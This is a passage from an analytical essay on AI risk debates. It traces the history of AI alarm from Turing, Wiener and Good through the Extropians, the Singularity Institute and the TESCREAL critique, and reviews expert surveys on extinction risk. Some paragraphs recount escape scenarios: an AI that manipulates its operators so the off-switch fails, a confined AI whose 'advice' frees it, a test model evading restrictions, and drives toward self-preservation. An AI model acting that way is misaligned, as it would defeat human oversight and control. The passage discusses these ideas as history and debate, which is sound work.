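The scenario also relies heavily on its most violent parts. A cyberattack on three continents would be a catastrophe in a healthy society too, and Kasirzadeh's version of 2040 includes private laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens. It is harder to see how much a biased hiring tool or an unfair risk score adds to the chance of collapse. The hypothesis still needs empirical research, as does the chain from rights violations to existential threats that Loi and colleagues proposed. Kasirzadeh calls for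 computer simulations to test it, and sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a sudden takeover. For now it is a reason to investigate the links between the two kinds of harm, but it doesn't show that reducing one would reduce the other by much.

### Incident reporting, and a conflict over inspectors

Some measures would help with both kinds of harm even if the links between them turn out to be weak. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that the two concerns mostly strengthen each other, because both require oversight at every stage from design to deployment. Incident reporting is one example. Kasirzadeh wants monitoring to track both individual AI incidents and how their effects add up across society. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), by Horvitz (who chaired the 2009 panel), Conitzer and colleagues, recommends audits and laws that give developers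 an incentive to report new and unexpected capabilities. Its ten priorities include both fairness and the "irrevocable" loss of human control.

Under a simple incident-reporting scheme, developers and the organisations that use their systems would have to tell a public body whenever a system caused serious harm or nearly did. A hospital might report software that underestimated how ill some patients were. A laboratory might report a model that tried to get around its restrictions during a test. Officials could look for common causes and warn others. The reports would give patients evidence for complaints and researchers a record of near misses, which is some of the data missing from estimates of catastrophic risk.

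Whether the law would benefit both groups depends on which incidents it covers. If it counted only those that killed people or caused great financial damage, most unfair decisions would go unreported. If it covered only products already on sale, it would miss incidents inside the laboratories.

Inspections are harder to share. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for centralised control of advanced AI, similar to the system for limiting nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks call for many bodies that each watch one part of society. Kasirzadeh would combine the two in tiers, but a government would still have to decide where to send its inspectors. If it can afford 200 and posts 150 to the few laboratories that build the most advanced models, it has 50 left for all the employers, lenders, hospitals and police forces that use AI. A larger budget would ease this trade-off but not remove it.

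### What remains of the priority claim

The priority claim puts near-term harms before speculative long-term ones. Read strictly, it means that nobody should work on preventing catastrophe until near-term harms are under control. The lead-time argument answers this convincingly, because new systems will keep causing new harms and under this rule the work would never start. Few of the critics go that far, and Lazar and colleagues, for example, wanted extreme risks to remain part of the conversation.

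A milder version of the objection is that near-term harms should get most of the effort, and supporters of early action can accept this. Price's rule requires only that someone take the danger seriously, and the expected-value argument supports prioritising near-term work whenever a programme on catastrophe would achieve very little. Because the first few researchers on a neglected problem tend to find the easiest improvements, a sensible division of effort would rarely give everything to one side. How much each side should get depends on how much it already has and what a little more would achieve.

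The claim can also rest on duty. A company whose software wrongly stopped someone's welfare payments owes that person a remedy, and funding research on extinction wouldn't fulfill that duty, however many expected lives the research would save. Thorstad mentions such duties of repair among the reasons for putting present needs ahead of the far future. The calculations in the worked example don't affect this argument, because it isn't about the total amount of good. But the duty falls on whoever caused the harm, so it gives less guidance to a charity or a research council that is free to choose what to fund. A duty to people alive today doesn't settle the matter either, since they would be among the victims of a catastrophe this century.

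Sætra and Danaher reject the division between near-term and long-term risks, but they accept that an excessive focus on extinction would be a real problem if attention is scarce. They treat whether it is scarce as a question the two sides could examine together. Kasirzadeh, who also rejects the division, asks safety researchers to give equal attention to how social harms build up. AI ethics researchers have reason to welcome that, though perhaps not Kasirzadeh's reason. They think a wrongful arrest matters because of what it does to the person arrested, whether or not it makes the collapse of civilisation more likely.

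## Whether the alarm began with transhumanist advocacy

People who say that alarm about AI came from transhumanists could mean that transhumanists came up with the idea, or that they built the movement that spread it. The idea is older than any transhumanist organisation concerned with AI, and some of the mathematicians who invented modern computing held it. But transhumanists did start much of the movement.

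### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory behind the modern computer, predicted in 1951 that once machines began to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He wrote this in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". In another BBC talk that year he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". His remarks were more predictions than calls to act, and he proposed no precautions.

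Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did mean to warn people. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His Science article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, which he wrote had led many people to dismiss the danger, or "pooh-poohed" it. He pointed to an IBM checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The program changed how it weighed the features of a position as it learned, so its programmer could no longer foresee its tactics.

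Wiener thought speed was one source of danger. A machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so they may not realize they should turn it off until it is too late. The other was a badly chosen purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody wants, and a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival. If people can't interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they need to be certain they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

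Wiener's warning doesn't require a machine smarter than people, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time. Ng and Etzioni's objection that general intelligence is far off therefore doesn't apply to it. Wiener also described the fault that Russell now finds in the "standard model" of AI. Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, published a rebuttal in Science that September, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what people have told it to do. So experts were disputing the danger in a leading journal 49 years before the panel met at Asilomar.

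I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, described the intelligence explosion several years before the 1965 paper that made it famous. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that it might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He evidently worried about jobs as well as superintelligence, because a 1962 book chapter of his added unemployment to the problems, along with overpopulation once machines had eliminated disease.

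Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that most people who quote the 1965 paper leave out two important parts. Good began the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought the machine was both necessary and dangerous. He wrote that his remarks might look fanciful, but that to him they seemed "very real and urgent, and worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". Some of the 2009 panellists attributed the urgency to non-experts, overlooking Good, whom their own charter cited.

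Good returned to the subject in a 1970 paper, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. Good proposed an association to study the implications and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He also explained why an off-switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend who its operators should be, suggest paying them well, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in the opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

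This history refutes the claim that transhumanists invented the alarm, but Turing, Good and Wiener did not arrive at it independently. Turing and Good had talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Turing and Wiener both referred to Samuel Butler, the English writer who argued in 1863 that machines would become the dominant species and that people should destroy them. Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* had also shown robots killing off humanity. The panel was therefore right that fiction shaped the worry, although scientists then gave their own reasons for it. The general public had also heard of the worry by then. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in the business magazine Fortune, Burck (1964) began with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice and said the computer was making these old fears more real.

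Muehlhauser also had a reason to give the subject a respectable history, since he ran the Singularity Institute, then the main organisation warning about superintelligence. But his quotations are accurate, and anyone can check them. He wrote that the ideas had changed gradually as they passed between people over many decades, rather than coming from "a Few Great Men".

### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

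Good's association did not appear in the 1970s. For the next two decades, the people who did most to develop the idea were on the edges of academia. The evidence that the alarm began with transhumanist advocacy is much stronger for this period.

Vernor Vinge first wrote about the singularity in the magazine Omni in January 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequences. A machine that intelligent would not be humanity's tool, Vinge wrote, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He listed physical extinction as one possibility and thought there might be worse ones.

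Vinge also doubted that anyone could prevent it. If one country banned such machines, he argued, another would build them for the competitive advantage. He thought confinement would fail too, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Yet he also hoped that people might reach superhuman intelligence themselves by working ever more closely with computers, and he admitted that he might want to become one of the godlike beings he imagined. Readers could therefore find both alarm and transhumanist hope in his essay.

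Many of those readers were Extropians, members of a mostly Californian movement that looked forward to technology ending ageing, scarcity and the limits of the human mind. They started an email list in 1991. Muehlhauser wrote that its members proposed "many important new ideas" in hundreds of discussions, and that Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed these ideas in public. The members had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so historians can't easily trace who thought of what.

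Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998. His 2002 paper defining existential risk appeared in a journal that had begun as the Journal of Transhumanism. In 2005 he founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument to a wide audience. The concept that later appeared in statements by AI companies' leaders therefore originated in the transhumanist movement. That does not mean Bostrom got his fear of extinction from transhumanism. People who hope for an enormously long and good future have more to lose from extinction, but people without such hopes can fear it too.

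Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as possible, and assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right thing to do. Within a few years he had decided this was a terrible mistake. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, an idea they traced to Good. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013.

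This order of events fits poorly with a simple version of the claim that the alarm began with transhumanist advocacy. Transhumanists were usually enthusiastic about superintelligence, and Yudkowsky came to his alarm by rejecting his own early enthusiasm. Transhumanism gave him the subject and an audience, but he had to argue against much of what that audience wanted.

### Kurzweil and the summits

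Horvitz and Selman chose Ray Kurzweil's book and film as their example of urgency among non-experts, rather than anything by the Singularity Institute. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045. He acknowledged dangers but mainly promised longer lives and expanded minds. The Singularity Institute, which was Yudkowsky's organization, held that a superintelligence would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals, and that nobody had done so.

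The panellists had some excuse for confusing the two. Kurzweil spoke at the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University in 2006, and sat on the institute's board for a few years. The institute ran the summits annually until 2012, with the investor Peter Thiel as an important donor, and to an outsider the speakers must have looked like one movement. But the confusion made the alarm easier to dismiss. Someone who thinks Kurzweil's dates are absurd has good reason to ignore his timetable, but would need another reason to ignore Wiener's bottle factory example.

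The summits also helped people who wanted to build advanced AI. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind, the AI company Hassabis founded with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. So transhumanist circles helped produce both the warnings about AI and one of the laboratories the warnings are about.

Effective altruism later brought in far more money. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for university research posts and helped Stuart Russell start his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. It also supported the Horizon fellowships, which place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. Muehlhauser moved from the Singularity Institute to Open Philanthropy and took charge of its grants on AI governance, which directly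 links the early advocates to present policy work. Whether such spending has diverted money and political attention from near-term harms is a separate question, but it gave the people who worried first the means to recruit others.

Scholars of the field mostly accept that it has transhumanist roots. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of research on AI safety and AI ethics, traces the safety field to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". It says that researchers at AI laboratories and universities turned these philosophers' concerns into a technical programme with the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". That paper asked, among other things, how to stop a system from causing damage as a side effect of its task, or from collecting its reward without doing what its designers wanted (reward hacking). *Axes for Sociotechnical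 Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) traces the field both to old worries about the singularity and to the recent use of machine learning in critical infrastructure. The second of these has nothing to do with transhumanism, and engineers would have run into problems like reward hacking anyway.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, make the most ambitious version of the origin claim in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper published in First Monday in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians believe that a singularity is coming and that people should help it go well. Modern cosmists want to spread minds, including digital ones, through the universe. The rationalist community grew around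 Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason better.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies share members, ideas and a vision of utopia that descends from Anglo-American eugenics. In the first wave, in the early twentieth century, governments tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, sometimes by forced sterilisation. Julian Huxley, a biologist and prominent British eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. A second wave followed when genetic technology seemed to let parents choose their children's traits without state compulsion. On this account, modern transhumanists adopted the goal of creating a superior kind of human, and artificial general intelligence became the means of achieving it or of replacing people altogether.

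They conclude that racism, ableism and other eugenic attitudes survive in the movement to build general AI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, instead of an all-knowing machine that nobody can test.

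Parts of the history are sound. In *Transhumanism*, the theologian Dürr also connects the movement with eugenics, and the overlap of people is easy to document. There is some evidence of the attitudes too. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropian list in the 1990s.

James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh called the thesis a conspiracy theory in a 2023 essay. That goes too far, since Gebru and Torres claim influence rather than a secret plan. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes the bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs and questions whether the label is informative. The label does little to explain alarm about AI, because it covers both Kurzweil, who is eager for superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who fears it and wants governments to ban it.

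The thesis also addresses a different question from the one the 2009 panel raised. According to its web page, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* addresses how general AI became a dominant goal and why people try to build it. Explaining the builders' ambitions wouldn't settle whether their machines would escape control. Gebru and Torres advise against building an all-knowing machine, which is close to what many of the people alarmed about AI now want, though for reasons Gebru and Torres reject. They also complain that engineers can't write a safety test for such a machine, which gives those engineers some cause for concern.

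### AI safety as an epistemic community

In the same issue of *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues studied how the concern spreads, asking how practices and institutions sustain the AI safety community. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* calls it an "epistemic community", meaning one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The paper examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

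Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities reinforce one another. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, chooses a career addressing AI risks and ends up building language models at a technology company. The student then reads safety papers on the same forums. Members like this student work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach people who have never heard of it. Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped the community grow in 2022, until his exchange, FTX, collapsed later that year. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes Ahmed and colleagues' study as an ethnography that notes a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk of intellectual monoculture.

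The study describes one community closely and deliberately leaves out others, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Economics students also join societies, read the field's famous books, compete for prizes and pick up a shared jargon. *Mind the Gap!* analyzed more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers both connect mainly with others in their own field, with only fragile links between the two. If insularity counts against safety researchers, it also counts to some degree against their critics in AI ethics.

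Still, AI safety is unusual in how it developed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths, such as review by people who don't already agree. Papers posted to a friendly forum can get sharp criticism of their details while nobody questions the premise.

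Members of the community have noticed the problem. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, found more disagreement with the standard story than the interviewer had expected. The experts most often described a disaster caused by an AI takeover, but some doubted the assumptions behind that story, and others feared a gradual loss of human influence or the collapse of institutions. Some said the community had been too insular and had trusted theoretical arguments too much. The sample was small and chosen by the interviewer, so it may not be typical, but these experts clearly did not all accept the standard story.

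### How Russell, Hinton and Bengio came to the concern

Alarm about AI risk spread beyond the transhumanist community, and the researchers who took it up came to it in different ways. The claim that the alarm began with transhumanist advocacy would still be well supported if the alarm had stayed within that community.

Russell's concern predates nearly all the organisations. The 1995 first edition of the standard AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig has a short section on what would happen if the field succeeded. Later editions cite Good, and Yudkowsky's work on designing a friendly AI, so influence also ran from the Singularity Institute into the mainstream. By 2014 Russell was warning the public.

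More researchers then took up the concern. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark. A second conference, held in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had also met, produced a set of principles for AI that several thousand researchers signed. The Future of Life Institute organised both conferences, and one of its founders, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, had been a donor to the Singularity Institute. The early advocates therefore did much to bring the experts together. But Selman, who had co-chaired that panel, said opinion had changed because machine perception was finally starting to work.

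Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, changed their minds later still. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it almost at once, which brains cannot do. Bengio signed the call for a pause that March, and said ChatGPT had made him greatly shorten his estimate of how long human-level AI might take to arrive.

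Neither man owed his career to a forum or a fellowship, and both had spent decades on the technology they were now warning about. They had certainly come across the older arguments, so they did not discover the danger independently. Their judgement still adds something, because they had long set those arguments aside and reconsidered them when the machines improved. LeCun saw the same machines and did not reconsider, so expertise did not make the conclusion unavoidable.

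### What origins can prove

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from, without examining the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it. The eugenics argument has the same problem. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression. Researchers now use them to measure whether an algorithm discriminates, and they work regardless of what Galton wanted them for.

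Gebru and Torres can reply that the attitudes they describe persist and do harm now. That reply avoids the fallacy, but it makes their case depend on evidence about today's systems and companies, and the history can only suggest where to look for it.

Origins do matter when they are the reason anyone has for trusting a belief. Most people can't assess arguments about superintelligence for themselves, so they rely on who believes them. How much a person's warning should count depends on how much likelier that person would be to give it if the danger were real. In terms of odds:

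*odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives the danger a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. A warning from an expert who would raise the alarm 60 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 20 percent of the time if it weren't, triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance. A warning from a campaigner who would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time either way leaves the odds at 1 to 9. The campaigner's warning isn't evidence of the danger, but it doesn't make the danger less likely, which people often miss when they use the origin claim to argue that the alarm is unfounded.

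A warning can be worthless if the people giving it were selected because they already believed it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computer science students fear a catastrophe, and a fellowship takes 50 people, all from those 100. A survey of the fellows will find that every one of them is worried, but that result reflects the admissions policy. Funding can have the same effect if grants go only to people who reach the expected conclusion. So can a closed community whose members all learned the argument from the same book, because 50 people who have read *Superintelligence* and nothing else have not reached their views independently.

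All three have probably inflated the apparent agreement within AI safety, so a head count of its members should carry little weight. There is less reason to think they explain the belief away. If people were concerned only because they had never heard a good counter-argument, hearing one should weaken their concern. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested something close to this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by bringing together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Weeks of discussion did little to close the gap, and the sceptics proved as hard to move as the concerned. Evidently the two groups were not divided by ignorance of each other's arguments.

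### The same test for sceptics

Some of the people who call the alarm overblown also have commercial interests in AI. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies and a business that teaches people to use AI. LeCun spent more than a decade at Facebook, later Meta, then left to start an AI company. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Each would have a reason to call the alarm overblown even if it weren't, so their confidence alone is weak evidence. But their interests don't affect whether their arguments are sound, including LeCun's claim that a desire to dominate has to come from evolution or design. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the most thorough case against alarm, are university researchers.

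Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue, extend the suspicion to all of computer science. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their view that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, readers should discount the field's reassuring papers as well as its alarming ones.

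The 2009 panel has a version of the selection problem too. People who expect AI to end badly are less likely to spend their careers building it, so a gathering of the field's leaders will lean towards optimism. Those leaders also depended on public goodwill for their grants. Their scepticism could still be right, and their specialist knowledge of what the machines of 2009 could do was valuable. But Wiener and Good published their reasoning, so readers can judge it regardless of who they were. The panel's interim report suggested that scientists explain why they were comfortable but did not give those reasons, so the main reason to believe the panel is its members' seniority.

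## How the panel's judgement has held up since 2009

The 2009 panel's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion have held up poorly, but the doubt itself has not yet been properly tested. The panel was better at foreseeing shorter-term problems. Several members, including both chairs, came to treat extinction as a risk that deserves priority, while others remained sceptical.

The chairs gave no probability and no date, so we can't test their forecast against a deadline. But we can check what the members said later, whether other experts agreed with them, and whether the facts they relied on have changed.

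### What the panellists came to think

About five years after Asilomar, Bart Selman prepared slides for the Future of Life Institute on how opinion had changed. Selman recalled that the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Since then, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. For fifty years, researchers had written reasoning and planning programs that relied on some other system to perceive their surroundings, and no system could do that well. Selman said that even Stanley, the robot car that won a desert race in 2005 for panellist Sebastian Thrun's team, drove "blind". Once machines began to see and hear, researchers could apply decades of older work to the real world.

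Deep learning had made the difference. Selman wrote that its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He noted in an aside that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This matters a great deal for the panel's credibility, because its scepticism relied on its members' sense of where AI was heading, and deep learning changed that direction within a few years and surprised most of them.

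Selman still saw large gaps in AI's abilities. He borrowed a puzzle from Oren Etzioni: if a large ball crashes through a table because it was made of Styrofoam, which of the two was made of Styrofoam? Language models now answer such questions easily. Selman also didn't think researchers agreed on what to do. Biologists in 1975 could physically contain dangerous organisms, but he thought technologies such as face recognition would be much harder to restrict. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, including separate programs that monitor a running system.

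Eric Horvitz was more guarded in *Reflections and Framing*, his 2014 memo founding Stanford's AI100 study, which listed loss of control among some eighteen topics. He asked whether a superintelligence that threatened humanity was possible, how one might arise, and what research would help. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", because studies might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or suggest how to make them less likely. The interim report had proposed telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were, whereas the memo left that likelihood for researchers to determine. Horvitz still expected that delays in deploying useful AI would do more damage than the things people feared, and he wanted researchers to consider whether anxiety about loss of control might slow or stop valuable research.

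By 2023 both of the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names twenty-five panel members, and at least four of the others signed too: David McAllester, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith and Michael Wellman. So did Ray Kurzweil, whom the chairs had earlier used as an example of urgency among non-experts. The center lists him under "Other Notable Figures" and Horvitz under "AI Scientists".

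Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign the statement, so the six may still believe what the panel said about probability. Their signatures are harder to reconcile with the panel's plan to reassure the public. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, also overstated what the signatures showed. It said the signatories were "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, but a list of names can only establish that many experts are worried. The release did add that it was crucial to address the harms people already feel.

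That the other members did not sign is weak evidence that they stayed sceptical, since people ignore open letters for many reasons, and David Waltz had died in 2012. Some did stay sceptical. In 2026, Andrew Ng still called warnings of extinction closer to fiction than science. Peter Stone chaired the AI100 panel that in 2016 found no imminent threat to humankind. Tom Dietterich is harder to classify. He declined to take part in the largest survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. But he wanted researchers to assess each risk carefully, and in November 2026 he signed the statement that called Anthropic unsafe.

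Seven of the original members, including Dietterich, Etzioni and both chairs, also served on a second presidential panel, whose report AAAI (2025) published as *Future of AI Research*. Its chapter on ethics and safety, which Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell led, calls it misleading to assign immediate harms to one group of researchers and future harms to another. The chapter also explains why AI researchers left long-term questions largely to outsiders. After several "winters", when the field lost its funding and reputation because they had promised too much, researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over. So when some panellists noticed in 2009 that the urgency came from non-experts, they were partly observing an effect of their own profession's reluctance to speculate.

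### What surveys of experts found

Within a few years of the panel, other experts were reporting more concern than it had. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that, and put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. But one of the four groups was made up of people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and they were more likely than most experts to expect human-level AI.

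The largest survey was in 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher is Katja Grace, invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The 1,321 people who answered this wording gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across the survey's different wordings, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

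Critics attacked the survey's design in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. The extinction question that produced the 5 percent median made no such assumption, but the complaint is fair for the questions that did. Someone who thinks such a machine has a 50 percent chance of ever being built, and a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity if it is built, should put the overall risk at 5 percent, but a headline could easily report 10 percent.

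Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. He thought such vague ideas obscured more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Others noted that funders linked to effective altruism had supported the group. Grace answered that AI researchers' concerns deserved at least one survey, and that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting extinction.

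Changes in wording moved the share of worried respondents by about 14 percentage points, but more than a third were worried under every wording. Non-response could matter more, because only about one in seven of the people invited took part. If everyone else would have put the risk below 10 percent, the share giving at least 10 percent would be only about 5 to 7 percent. Even under that extreme assumption, at least a thousand researchers would have seen a serious danger. Self-selected groups can be badly misleading. For example, an audience at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 percent in answer to a very similar question before an event on existential risk from AI.

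Dates vary even more with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, 14 years earlier than the date from the survey's first round in 2016. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the median answer was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so researchers evidently do not have a settled date in mind.

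AAAI surveyed its community for the 2025 report and received 475 replies, about 20 percent from students and 67 percent from people based mainly in academia. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* highlights the result closest to the 2009 panel's doubts, that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey also found that 77 percent cared more about designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than about pursuing general intelligence directly. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, about 62 percent thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

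AI soon exceeded some of these expectations. In a separate 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one, on the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). This doesn't refute the 76 percent, because a proof is not general intelligence and the agents owed their ability to more than scale. Believers in symbolic methods can also point out that a computer checked the proof by formal logic. But it does show that an expert's feeling that a major achievement is many years away offers little reassurance.

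### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected it to develop drives to preserve itself.

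About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, so even if they all agreed, roughly 75 percent of the others must have too. Yet 42 percent of respondents agreed that general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Since the two figures total 119 percent, at least 19 percent of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Their position resembles that of the 2009 panel, which wanted research on keeping systems within bounds but thought the radical outcomes were remote.

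Field also found that the least concerned people knew least about the arguments. 63 percent of respondents either had never heard of instrumental convergence, the usual reply to LeCun, or knew only the name. Field concludes that advocates should explain their basic concepts better. That might help, but people's lack of concern could also explain why they know little, because people who find a worry implausible rarely read much about it. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning methods.

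In the forecasting study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the two groups ended at 20 percent and 0.12 percent even though each could summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that better explanation would not be enough to settle the disagreement. The two figures do not show the range of expert opinion, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. Nine of the eleven sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and only two were experts in the subject. All eleven concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism.

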